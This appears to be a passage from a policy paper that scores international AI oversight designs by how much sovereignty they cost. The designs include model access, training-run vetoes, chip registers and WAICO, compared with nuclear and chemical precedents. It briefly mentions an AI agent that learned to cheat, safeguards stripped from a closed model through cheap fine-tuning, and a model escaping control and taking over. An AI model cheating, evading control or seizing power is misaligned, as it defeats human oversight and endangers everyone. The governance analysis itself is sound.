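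The convention's record is also mixed. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared industrial sites, so companies evidently can tolerate foreign inspectors. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how effective managed access would be against a reluctant government. The United States hedged from the start with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right, and that bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. American legislators might well want the same two protections for weights.

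### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. An international body can download and test these models without anyone's permission, at no sovereignty cost to the state where they were developed. If all frontier models were open, there would be little left to negotiate about access to finished models.

Not all models have open weights, and studying the open ones may not show what the closed ones can do. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results in the Amazon report, but Anthropic judged that those results exposed none of Mythos's special hacking abilities. Published weights also don't include much of what investigators would want, such as the training records that could show how an agent learned to cheat. Nor can investigators use them to examine the next model, which the company may already be using internally.

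Open release strengthens the case for letting outsiders test a model before publication. Nobody can recall published weights, so later tests can't change the outcome.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* raises a different worry, that restrictions push people towards models and suppliers that nobody supervises. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. The paper also points out that closed models can be tampered with. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by retraining it through the company's own service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. This is a reasonable argument against relying on secrecy, but not against testing a model before release, which restricts nobody unless a government acts on the result.

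A state whose leading companies publish their weights gives up little under an access treaty that opens finished models to inspectors. The sacrifice is much greater for states whose companies keep their weights private, at present mainly the United States.

### The score

The table scores five designs for a state that hosts a frontier developer. All the binding ones exempt national security.

| Design | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Access depth | Total |
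| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary queries to an unreleased model, with or without safeguards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Binding right to query unreleased models | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Binding right to inspect internal workings, or weights on the owner's premises | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Binding duty to hand over a copy of the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| The EU's powers, for a member state such as France | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

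No choice of positive weights reverses this order. The EU's powers rank highest because the Commission can fine a company or withdraw its model, as well as examine the model.

Inspecting weights and handing over a copy get the same score because the scale stops at 3. This is a fault in the scale, since governments would surely not be indifferent between the two. Adding a fourth level for access that nobody can revoke would raise the copy's score to 14. That would rank it above the EU's powers, unless the Commission used those powers to take a copy too.

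The national security exemption may matter more here than for any less intrusive function. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. If the exemption covered every model that an intelligence agency uses, inspectors might be unable to request the models they most wanted to see.

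## International approval of training runs

Under international approval, a developer must get permission from an international body before starting a large training run, because testing a finished model comes too late to stop anyone from building it. The body can refuse even if the developer's own government has no objection.

Three weaker arrangements resemble approval but leave the decision with the state:

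- Notice means that a state tells others a run is about to start.
- Consultation means that states agree on a threshold, usually an amount of compute. Before a company crosses it, its government must hear an international body's advice, but then decides alone.
- Certification means that each state licenses runs on its own territory, and an international body judges whether its licensing system is good enough.

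Existing thresholds are milder still. A company that crosses the EU's threshold takes on extra duties, as Ansari describes, but doesn't need permission to cross it. As of December 2026, no state had let an international body decide whether a training run could start.

### Where the sovereignty cost jumps

The table scores six designs for a state that hosts a frontier developer. All are binding, and all but the last exempt national security.

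| Design | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Access depth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of a run | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Consultation above a threshold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Certification of national licensing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Veto based on a written plan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Veto with inspection of code, data and model | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| The same, without the exemption | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

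All six get 2 for precision because states could still argue over what counts as one run, however exact the number of operations.

A veto with inspection scores five points higher in total than certification. One point comes from the power to refuse, and four come from the access the body needs to check what a run involves instead of relying on the developer's written plan. These figures count access twice. The difference would be three points if access counted once and seven if it counted three times, and the veto with inspection scores higher under any positive weights.

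Giving the power to refuse a single point probably understates its importance. A government that loses its certificate can still let the run go ahead and accept the consequences, but under a veto it has promised to stop one of its companies from doing something its own law may allow.

### Four proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes that national regulators license each training run above a threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations. The company would tell its regulator in advance what training method, data and hardware it planned to use. An International AI Organization would certify states that had put common standards into law and could enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of AI-dependent products from uncertified states, and could also withhold chips from them.

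Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that adopt these trade restrictions. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, so each government tends to leave it to the others. Under this rule, governments would instead have to make an effort to avoid punishing it. There is a precedent in aviation, where American regulators can bar a country's airlines from the US if that country falls short of international safety standards.

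They say that letting governments choose how to meet the standards would preserve national sovereignty. This is largely true of secrets, because the home regulator keeps the company's files. The claim is less convincing for authority, because a small country that depends on exports would have little choice about which standards to adopt. The scheme would not need a treaty, and without one its score would fall from 8 to 6, though the pressure to comply would be the same.

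Belfield's plan, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts with national regulators. They might in time approve frontier runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected abilities, security and testing plans. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and perhaps send inspectors. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states that failed to comply could not import the newest chips in large quantities. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile.

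China is the main gap in the plan. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, given the hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could restrain Chinese runs only by withholding chips, which American export controls already do. Britain and Japan would then be accepting inspectors even though China was not.

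*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "compute pause button" that would build the power to refuse approval into the chips. Each advanced chip would be licensed for a set number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down severely until a national regulator or treaty body renewed its licence. The licensing authority would consider how many operations the chip had done, who owned it, where it was and whether the owner followed safety rules. A state that refused to take part would face export bans and sanctions, and the authority could stop renewing licences for chips the state already had.

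A licensing system that uses the chips' existing software could be ready within a year, but a determined owner might tamper with it or forge a licence. More secure hardware would take several years. A developer could also split a large run into small ones that each stay within the limit. The sovereignty cost depends mainly on who issues the licences. Licensing by a national regulator involves no international approval, whereas a treaty body could deny a state the use of machines on its own soil without sending inspectors there.

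The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until developers know how to do it safely. It divides training runs by size:

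- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to reach that level.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, the treaty bans the run, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The inspectors would see all the training code and data, but could not take any away. The treaty's technical body could ask for saved copies of the model, including the finished one, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. States outside the treaty would get no AI chips and might face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop a forbidden project. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips. Hathaway's argument that states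 can take back the authority they delegate would therefore give them little reassurance.

Most states would lose more sovereignty under the MIRI draft than the United States and China would. Those two would be the initial members of a council in which each could veto the technical body's decisions. A French company would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, while France would have no veto over American or Chinese runs unless the council admitted it.

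The proposals also differ on where a ban should begin. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with fixed ceilings, which range a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a cautious ceiling, slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

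Any fixed ceiling on compute becomes less restrictive as training grows more efficient. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that previously took 9 × 10²⁴. The draft treaty has two provisions to address this, and both add to the sovereignty cost. The head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to agree. States would also have to ban research that makes training more efficient, so the treaty would restrict their scientists' work as well as the use of their data centres.

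### One run under two systems

Suppose states have agreed that any training run above 10²⁵ operations needs approval, and a South Korean company plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵. On 10,000 H100s, the run would take about five weeks at the optimistic speed MIRI's researchers assume.

Under certification:

1. The company sends its plan to the South Korean regulator.
2. The regulator asks for changes, then grants a licence.
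3. The run starts. The international body has not seen the plan.
4. At its next audit, the body examines South Korea's law and the regulator's records. If it finds the licensing too lax, it can withdraw the certificate, and other states can restrict trade.

Under a direct veto with MIRI's inspection procedure:

1. South Korea reports the run before it starts.
2. Foreign inspectors read the code and examine the data at the company's site.
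3. They approve the run, demand changes or refuse. If they refuse, the run does not start, even if the South Korean government wants it to.
4. During training, the international body can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause.

| | Certification | Direct veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision on the run | Stays with South Korea | Goes to the international body |
| Licensing law and records | Must meet a common standard and be open to auditors | Matter less, because the body judges the run itself |
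| Training code and data | Stay with the company and its regulator | Open to foreign inspectors |
| The model | Stays with the company | Copies go to the body on request |
| Timetable | Depends on the regulator | Depends on foreign inspectors as well |

If the regulator makes a mistake, certification may not reveal it until after the model exists. The threat of lost trade gives South Korea a reason to license carefully in general, but only the veto can stop a particular run. Giving up the extra sovereignty therefore does add safety, provided the inspectors can recognise a dangerous run.

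### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which Bernard Baruch presented to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an International Atomic Development Authority would have owned and controlled every "dangerous" activity, from uranium mining to enrichment. States would have needed its licence for other nuclear work. This would have made compliance simple to check, since any government that possessed an enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules.

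Baruch also wanted automatic punishment for violations, which went much further than the American report on which he based the plan. No great power could have used its veto in the UN Security Council to block it. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded his speech but criticised this clause in private as "unrealistic".

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether atomic disarmament should come before or after international control. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable by the Australian foreign minister, quotes the American terms. Once a system of control and punishment was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and ensure that the authority received the know-how. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first, with all stocks destroyed within three months of ratification.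 The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto over any system of control, according to an American government summary held by ICAAD.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb, and the United States would have had to give up the bomb before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet Union later offered to let the ban and the controls take effect together, but it still rejected the majority's plan.

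Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that by December even allies such as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were losing patience with American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate decision. The commission nevertheless adopted its report on 30 December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan failed because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

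The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better design. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan's failure is therefore only moderate evidence that the veto or the timetable was the obstacle.

The MIRI draft avoids the 1946 quarrel over vetoes by giving both leading powers a veto, so neither can be outvoted. But this weakens the treaty where it matters most, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the whole council's agreement. The United States could block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Xinjiang. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, on the threat of force. The problem of timing could also return, because a ban on large new runs would leave existing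 models in use. Whichever country was behind when the ban began might object to staying behind.

### Would refusal cost more?

Many people would dismiss international approval as implausible without a crisis. The argument runs as follows:

1. A veto over training runs takes away a decision that governments regard as vital to their security and economy.
2. It would achieve little without the United States and China, which have the most to lose.
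3. States give up this much control only if they expect refusal to be worse.
4. Without a crisis, the American and Chinese governments will not expect that.
5. So they will not accept a veto without a crisis.

The record so far supports the argument. The United States has rejected compulsory licensing even by its own government, and neither power has accepted an international chip register, which would require them to give up much less sovereignty. MIRI's researchers wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development.

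The best reply accepts the third premise but uses it to support the opposite conclusion. If a model escaped human control and took over, every government would lose its authority, including those that had refused inspectors in order to protect it. A government could therefore lose more sovereignty by refusing inspectors than by accepting them. The MIRI draft comes close to this argument when it describes superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to everyone, though it focuses mainly on human survival.

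The comparison can be written down. Let V be the sovereignty a state gives up by accepting the veto, and L what it would lose if a model escaped everyone's control. Let p be the chance of that happening without the agreement, and q the chance with it. Accepting costs less when

V < (p − q)L

If losing all sovereignty counts as a loss of 100 and the veto as a loss of 8, an agreement that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% is worth accepting, because it prevents an average loss of 9. An agreement that cuts the chance only to 5% prevents an average loss of 5, which is too little to justify the veto. The 10% is close to a probability of human extinction from AI that MIRI's researchers attribute to many experts, and the other numbers are invented. A state that also counted its citizens' lives would set L far higher and accept the veto for a much smaller reduction in risk.

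A government could reasonably disagree with the sum on three points. It might think p is tiny. It might expect its own companies to keep control of their models, in which case winning the race would increase its power over other states. Or it might doubt that q would be much lower than p, because others would cheat or stay out. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The reply therefore supports a veto that both powers accept, but gives neither much reason to stop alone.

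Governments may also fail to act on a good argument. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council on 23 September that the dangers were "real and imminent", and called for the licensing of frontier AI. Two months later, President Trump still opposed global rules. So the reply gives governments a reason to accept a veto before a crisis, but the fourth premise remains a fair prediction of what they will do.

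An international veto over training runs may become more intrusive the longer governments wait to adopt it. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could keep the option of halting frontier development in case they later judge the risk unacceptable. Its plan would move AI chips into monitored data centres and would have to cover even small clusters that could run a catastrophically dangerous model. If such models already exist when governments decide to act, inspectors will have to monitor the computers that run them as well as those that train new ones. A government that doubts the danger today could still have reason to let others track its chips without giving anyone a veto.

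## Whether the functions can be put in a single order

A function's score depends heavily on its design, so ranking the six requires choosing one design for each. The table uses the UN's scientific panel and the safety institutes' common testing guidance because both exist and work. For each of the other four functions, it uses a binding design that is strong enough to be useful and has an exemption for national security. It does not use the US–China incident channel, which would have scored 0, because neither government has promised to send anything through it. O, P, D and A stand for obligation, precision, delegation and access depth.

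| Function and design | O | P | D | A | Equal weights | Access doubled | Accepted by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment: the UN panel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Near-universal |
| Evaluation methods: common guidance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Voluntary |
| Incident notification: AI version of the health regulations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | Bilateral, with no duty to notify |
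| Compute monitoring: chip register and visits | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 | Nothing |
| Access to models: inspection of weights on the owner's premises | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | Regional in the EU, voluntary elsewhere |
| Approval of training runs: veto with inspection | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Nothing |

Of the 15 pairs of functions, 13 keep their order under any positive weights. Compute monitoring and access to models tie at 9 when the four dimensions count equally. Doubling the weight of access ranks access to models higher but does not reverse the order of any pair, while monitoring would rank higher if access counted for less than the rest. Compute monitoring would also rank above approval of training runs if precision counted for more than delegation and access together.

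Both exceptions arise because compute monitoring scores 3 for precision. It gets that score because a register lists chips by serial number, which is a poor reason to call monitoring intrusive. If precision is left out of the scoring, compute monitoring ranks below access and approval whatever the weights, but scientific assessment and evaluation methods then tie.

More seriously, the table compares two voluntary designs with four binding ones, so part of the jump from 2 to 8 reflects that choice rather than the functions. Counting only delegation and access, with access still doubled, gives totals of 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The order stays the same, except that the bottom two tie.

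States' acceptance of these functions mostly follows the scores. The exception is that EU members have accepted deep access to models, though mostly to foreign ones, while no state has accepted a chip register.

### Need and cost

Other authors have sorted similar functions by how much they need international institutions, which produces a different order.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), an interim report by the experts the Secretary-General appointed to the UN AI Advisory Body, arranges seven functions from lowest to highest "institutional hardness". Scanning for future risks and building scientific consensus together rank lowest. They are followed by compatible rules, common standards, help with developing and using AI, and collaboration on data, compute and talent. Reporting and peer review rank second highest, and compliance with norms ranks highest.

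This scale matches the order by sovereignty cost at both ends but not in the middle. Collaboration on compute and talent ranks above common standards on this scale because it needs money, buildings and staff. But it takes hardly any authority from the states that join, and most of them would receive more than they put in.

The UN AI Advisory Body also estimated how long each function would take to set up. One of the quickest, at 6 to 12 months, was rating AI models on a scale from low to "untenable" risk. A small group of experts could organise that easily enough, but the ratings would include upcoming models, so someone would need access to them before release. Governments have so far left that access to voluntary agreements. The estimates were also optimistic. Scientific assessment was also expected to take 6 to 12 months, but the UN's panel published its first report about 30 months later.

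Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, sort nine policy areas by four incentives to cooperate:

- Harm crosses borders.
- Companies can move to places with weaker rules.
- Some governments lack the capacity to regulate alone.
- Different national rules need to work together.

They find strong benefits in five areas: oversight of companies that provide compute, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution, and reducing bias.

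The table matches both schemes to the six functions, approximately.

| Function | Sovereignty cost | Time to set up, by the UN AI Advisory Body | Benefit of cooperation, by Dennis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | 1 | 6–12 months | Not rated |
| Evaluation methods | 2 | 12–24 months | Strong |
| Incident notification | 8 | Over 36 months | Strong |
| Compute monitoring | 11 | Over 36 months | Strong for compute providers, lower or mixed for chip distribution |
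| Access to models | 12 | 6–12 months for risk ratings, over 36 for verification | Not rated separately from evaluations |
| Approval of training runs | 13 | Over 36 months | Not rated |

Evaluation methods and the oversight of compute providers both bring strong benefits, but their sovereignty costs are nine points apart. Dennis and colleagues measure the benefits to states collectively, whereas a government deciding whether to join cares about the difference between those benefits and the sovereignty it would give up. The need for international oversight and its sovereignty cost may also rise together, because an AI system that could do serious harm abroad is often one its government wants to keep for itself.

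The balance also differs between states, since a country without its own testers has much to gain and few models to expose.

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, sorts by danger instead. He proposes three layers:

1. Binding rules would cover only loss of control over frontier systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply above a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with demonstrated ability well beyond earlier models.
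2. Voluntary cooperation would cover evaluation methods, formats for incident reports, documentation and the recognition of one another's assessments.
3. States would keep full discretion over everything else, including deployment, content, data and industrial policy.

His model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards, such as extra capital and closer supervision, for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banks to national regulators.

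Stauffacher argues that agreeing to avoid a disaster for everyone does not really constrain any country's development. That is true of the promise itself, but most of the sovereignty cost comes from proving to rivals that a state is keeping it, which may require inspectors. The most dangerous systems most need binding rules, but they are also the ones states least want to open to inspection. He partly allows for this by keeping the binding rules narrow and pairing them with help for poorer countries to obtain AI, without which he expects no broad agreement.

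### The same function in different designs

The sovereignty cost depends on a function's design as well as on the function itself. Incident notification alone ranges from 0 points for the US–China channel to 10 for a treaty with a right to investigate, while all six designs in the combined table span only 12 points.

Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, treats centralisation, strength of monitoring and scope as separate choices in governing AI. Each can vary while the function stays the same.

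The first factor is scope. The UN panel and the Council of Europe convention both leave out military AI. Two recent arrangements that touch on national security, the US–China channel and the exchange of sensitive reports between Britain and Canada, each involve only two states. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a wider group, under a treaty on conventional weapons, as the UN AI Advisory Body noted. A chip register that covered military data centres would be much harder for states to accept, although its score would barely change.

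The number of parties matters too. A binding duty to notify one other state scores 6, and a duty to notify an international body that can make its own enquiries scores 8. But the scale ignores who the other party is. American officials would presumably rather describe a security flaw to Britain than to China, although a warning to China might do more to prevent a war.

A state can monitor compute without giving up sovereignty if it places the duty on companies and keeps the reports at home. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how cloud companies could use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a customer is training a model or using one, and how much compute the work takes. If American law made Amazon report this to an American regulator, the United States would give up no sovereignty. If a treaty then obliged the regulator to send a confidential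 yearly total abroad, the score would be 7. Letting foreign inspectors check the chips behind the total would raise it to 11.

A mild function in a harsh design can therefore have a higher sovereignty cost than an intrusive function in a gentle one.

| Milder function, harsh design | Total | More intrusive function, gentle design | Total | When the first scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
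| Scientific panel with a binding right to company data | 7 | Voluntary queries to an unreleased model | 6 | If access counts less than triple |
| Binding recognition of foreign test results | 9 | Confidential yearly declaration of compute | 7 | Under any positive weights |
| Incident notification with a right to investigate | 10 | Veto over training runs based on a written plan | 9 | If access counts more than once |

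Small changes to a mandate can have the same effect. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's scientific panel regularly review the threshold for his binding rules. If states had to accept its conclusion, the panel, which now scores 1, would decide which companies international law covers.

The function still limits the scores a design can receive. An international veto over training runs always scores 3 for delegation, because the body's decision binds the state. An assessment that uses only published work always scores 0 for access. Within those limits, the score depends mostly on the design, so the combined table ranks particular designs rather than functions. A negotiator could reasonably use it to predict which of two typical proposals will meet more resistance, but should score the actual text before relying on the prediction.

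### An organisation with almost no oversight

States also join AI bodies that oversee hardly anything. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more states signed at the end of July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

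According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the agreement tasks WAICO with matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, helping them build capacity, coordinating strategies and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. It covers only civilian AI. Its listed functions do not include testing models, inspecting data centres or passing on incident reports.

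A council will take decisions by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so if all 38 founders ratified, 26 could meet and 18 of them could outvote the rest. Members can leave on a year's notice. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras considers this a weakness because the organisation could start work as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

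WAICO would score about O1 P0 D1 A0, a total of 2. Members can be outvoted, but mostly on coordination and projects, and no outsider gets to see anything members want to keep private. The annual contributions are a financial cost and do not count toward the score.

A treaty's legal form and number of signatures are therefore poor guides to how much oversight states will tolerate. WAICO rests on a treaty, but only the safety institutes' network, which has no treaty, has tested any models. Participants in a July Brookings discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, though that may be unfair to members who joined for practical help. Brookings also reports that, in consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem to value an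 international AI body mainly for what it can give them.

### One overseer or many

Functions with such different costs are easier to accept separately. Suppose a government values incident notification at 9 and approval of training runs at 5 (both values are invented), on the same scale as their costs of 8 and 13. If different bodies offer the two functions, the government accepts notification and refuses approval. If a single agency insists on both, the government would gain 14 and lose 21, so it refuses both.

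*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) makes a broader case for separate bodies. No single institution runs the internet. One group develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate number resources, and another organisation coordinates critical identifiers such as domain names. Security developed similarly after the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988. Response teams grew up around particular networks, sectors and countries, and since 1990 a forum called FIRST has helped them share what they learn.

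For AI, he would build testing capacity in many countries and connect it through common standards. A researcher in Nairobi might notice problems with language or public services that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss. He also thinks governments need their own experts to make sovereign decisions about AI, because otherwise they depend on companies or foreign assessments. On this view, a network can increase a state's control, much as shared evaluation methods do.

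Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, add that only networked governance is fast enough to keep up with AI. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) similarly consider strengthening the existing set of overlapping bodies the most realistic course, because AI is central to interstate competition and international institutions work badly. The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for humanity*, also favours a distributed architecture with light institutions.

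In September 2026, the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call, led by Finland and Norway, for mandatory testing of AI models before release. Komaitis supports the testing but doubts their proposal to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain levels of ability.

The internet is a weak precedent for verification. Networks follow shared technical standards because a network that ignores them cannot exchange traffic with the others. A company that skips a safety test is not cut off in this way, and may release its model sooner. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* asks how governments can be sure that nobody is carrying out a secret frontier training run. A network of willing institutes cannot give that assurance, because a state that wants to hide a run can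 stay outside it.

Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. He wants to correct this by spreading expertise, but concentration also makes a single inspectorate more practical. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the small number of companies with enough computing power as one reason compute is suitable for verification.

The better arrangement probably depends on the function. Several institutes can test the same model and learn from their disagreements, and an incident report is no less useful when sent to two places. But a chip register works only if it accounts for every chip. If the United States and its allies kept one register and China and its partners kept another, a chip could leave the first and never appear in the second. To find it, the two sides would have to share their records, giving up much of the secrecy that separate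 registers were meant to protect.

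## Whether less intrusive functions lead to more intrusive ones

By December 2026, states had accepted joint scientific reports and voluntary tests but no international chip register and no veto over training runs. Many supporters of stronger oversight regard the mild functions as a first stage. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mild functions give governments shared knowledge, experienced staff and some trust in one another.
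2. States refuse intrusive functions mainly because they lack these things.
3. Governments that oppose further growth will not manage to stop it.
4. Mild functions therefore lead to intrusive ones in time.

Some plans for AI depend on less intrusive functions leading to more intrusive ones. In the staged path that accompanies MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would begin by tracking chips and exchanging information, and other countries would join in with voluntary disclosures. The two countries would then test ways to verify how chips are used, and their methods would become the framework for a wider treaty. Klein and Patrick similarly expect progress to start with non-binding declarations that international organisations gradually absorb into their work.

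### Spillover and framework conventions

The theory behind the argument comes from Ernst Haas, a political scientist whose 1958 book *The Uniting of Europe* studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Haas expected governments that shared a coal market to find that they also needed common rules for the railways that carried the coal. He also expected companies and unions to start lobbying the new authority and support its growth. He called this process "spillover". In AI, two governments that shared a test of models' hacking ability might find it of little use without access to each other's unreleased models, and then agree to grant that access.

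Events soon complicated the theory. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the European Community's meetings, and a compromise the next year limited majority voting. In 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Integration picked up again in the 1980s, after one government's resistance had slowed it for about twenty years.

Treaty negotiators use a more deliberate method, starting with a framework convention that sets a general aim and creates institutions, and later adding protocols with exact duties. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) explains why this often suits states: agreement that a problem exists takes time, governments can try out a policy before it binds them, rules can follow the science, and trust in an institution depends on its record. One of its examples is the 1979 convention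 on acid rain in Europe. States disagreed about how serious acid rain was, so the convention provided for monitoring and research instead of emission cuts. The results helped persuade governments to act, and protocols on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants followed.

### Whether mild functions build knowledge and trust

The best evidence that less intrusive functions lead to more intrusive ones comes from seismology. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests but exempted underground ones, partly because negotiators doubted that seismologists could reliably detect them. In 1976 Sweden proposed that countries pool their seismic recordings. The disarmament conference in Geneva created a Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July to work out how (Console, *The GSE Story*). The group could study, report and run trials, but it had no authority over any state.

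In the group's first trial, in 1984, countries exchanged measurements taken from their recordings. In the second, which the group began planning in 1987, they exchanged the recordings as well. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists experts from 32 countries who had presented national research to the group, including Americans, Soviets, Chinese, Indians and Pakistanis. The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating a complete test ban. Ringdal (1996) gave the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty.

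The treaty's monitoring organisation took on people as well as methods from the earlier group. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years, then worked on verification for the new organisation until 2016.

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, is a less encouraging case. It bans the weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but for about three decades fewer than half did so in a typical year. The Soviet Union took part while hiding an enormous weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992.

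The seismic exchange was easier for others to check than the exchange of laboratory lists. An earthquake or explosion shakes instruments in many countries, so seismologists can compare a foreign recording with their own. Nobody could check a Soviet list of laboratories this way. Shared tests of released AI models resemble the seismic exchange, because any competent institute can repeat them. National reports on AI incidents are closer to the lists of laboratories.

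### What blocks the intrusive functions

The end of the Cold War probably did more than any seismic discovery to start negotiations on a complete test ban. By the late 1960s, seismic monitoring had already reached the standard that negotiators had wanted in 1963. But they did not start work on the treaty until January 1994, and in the three decades after 1963 the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, the ban should have come much sooner.

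The experts' preparation helped once talks began. Under the mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, delegates were to take the group's work into account. By the end of the 1995 session, the draft still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording, according to the Acronym Institute, but delegates had largely agreed on the monitoring system. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The seismologists probably saved the delegates years, although they did not create the political will for a ban.

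The ozone treaties grew much faster. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required research and the exchange of information but no cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out. New knowledge clearly contributed, since scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985.

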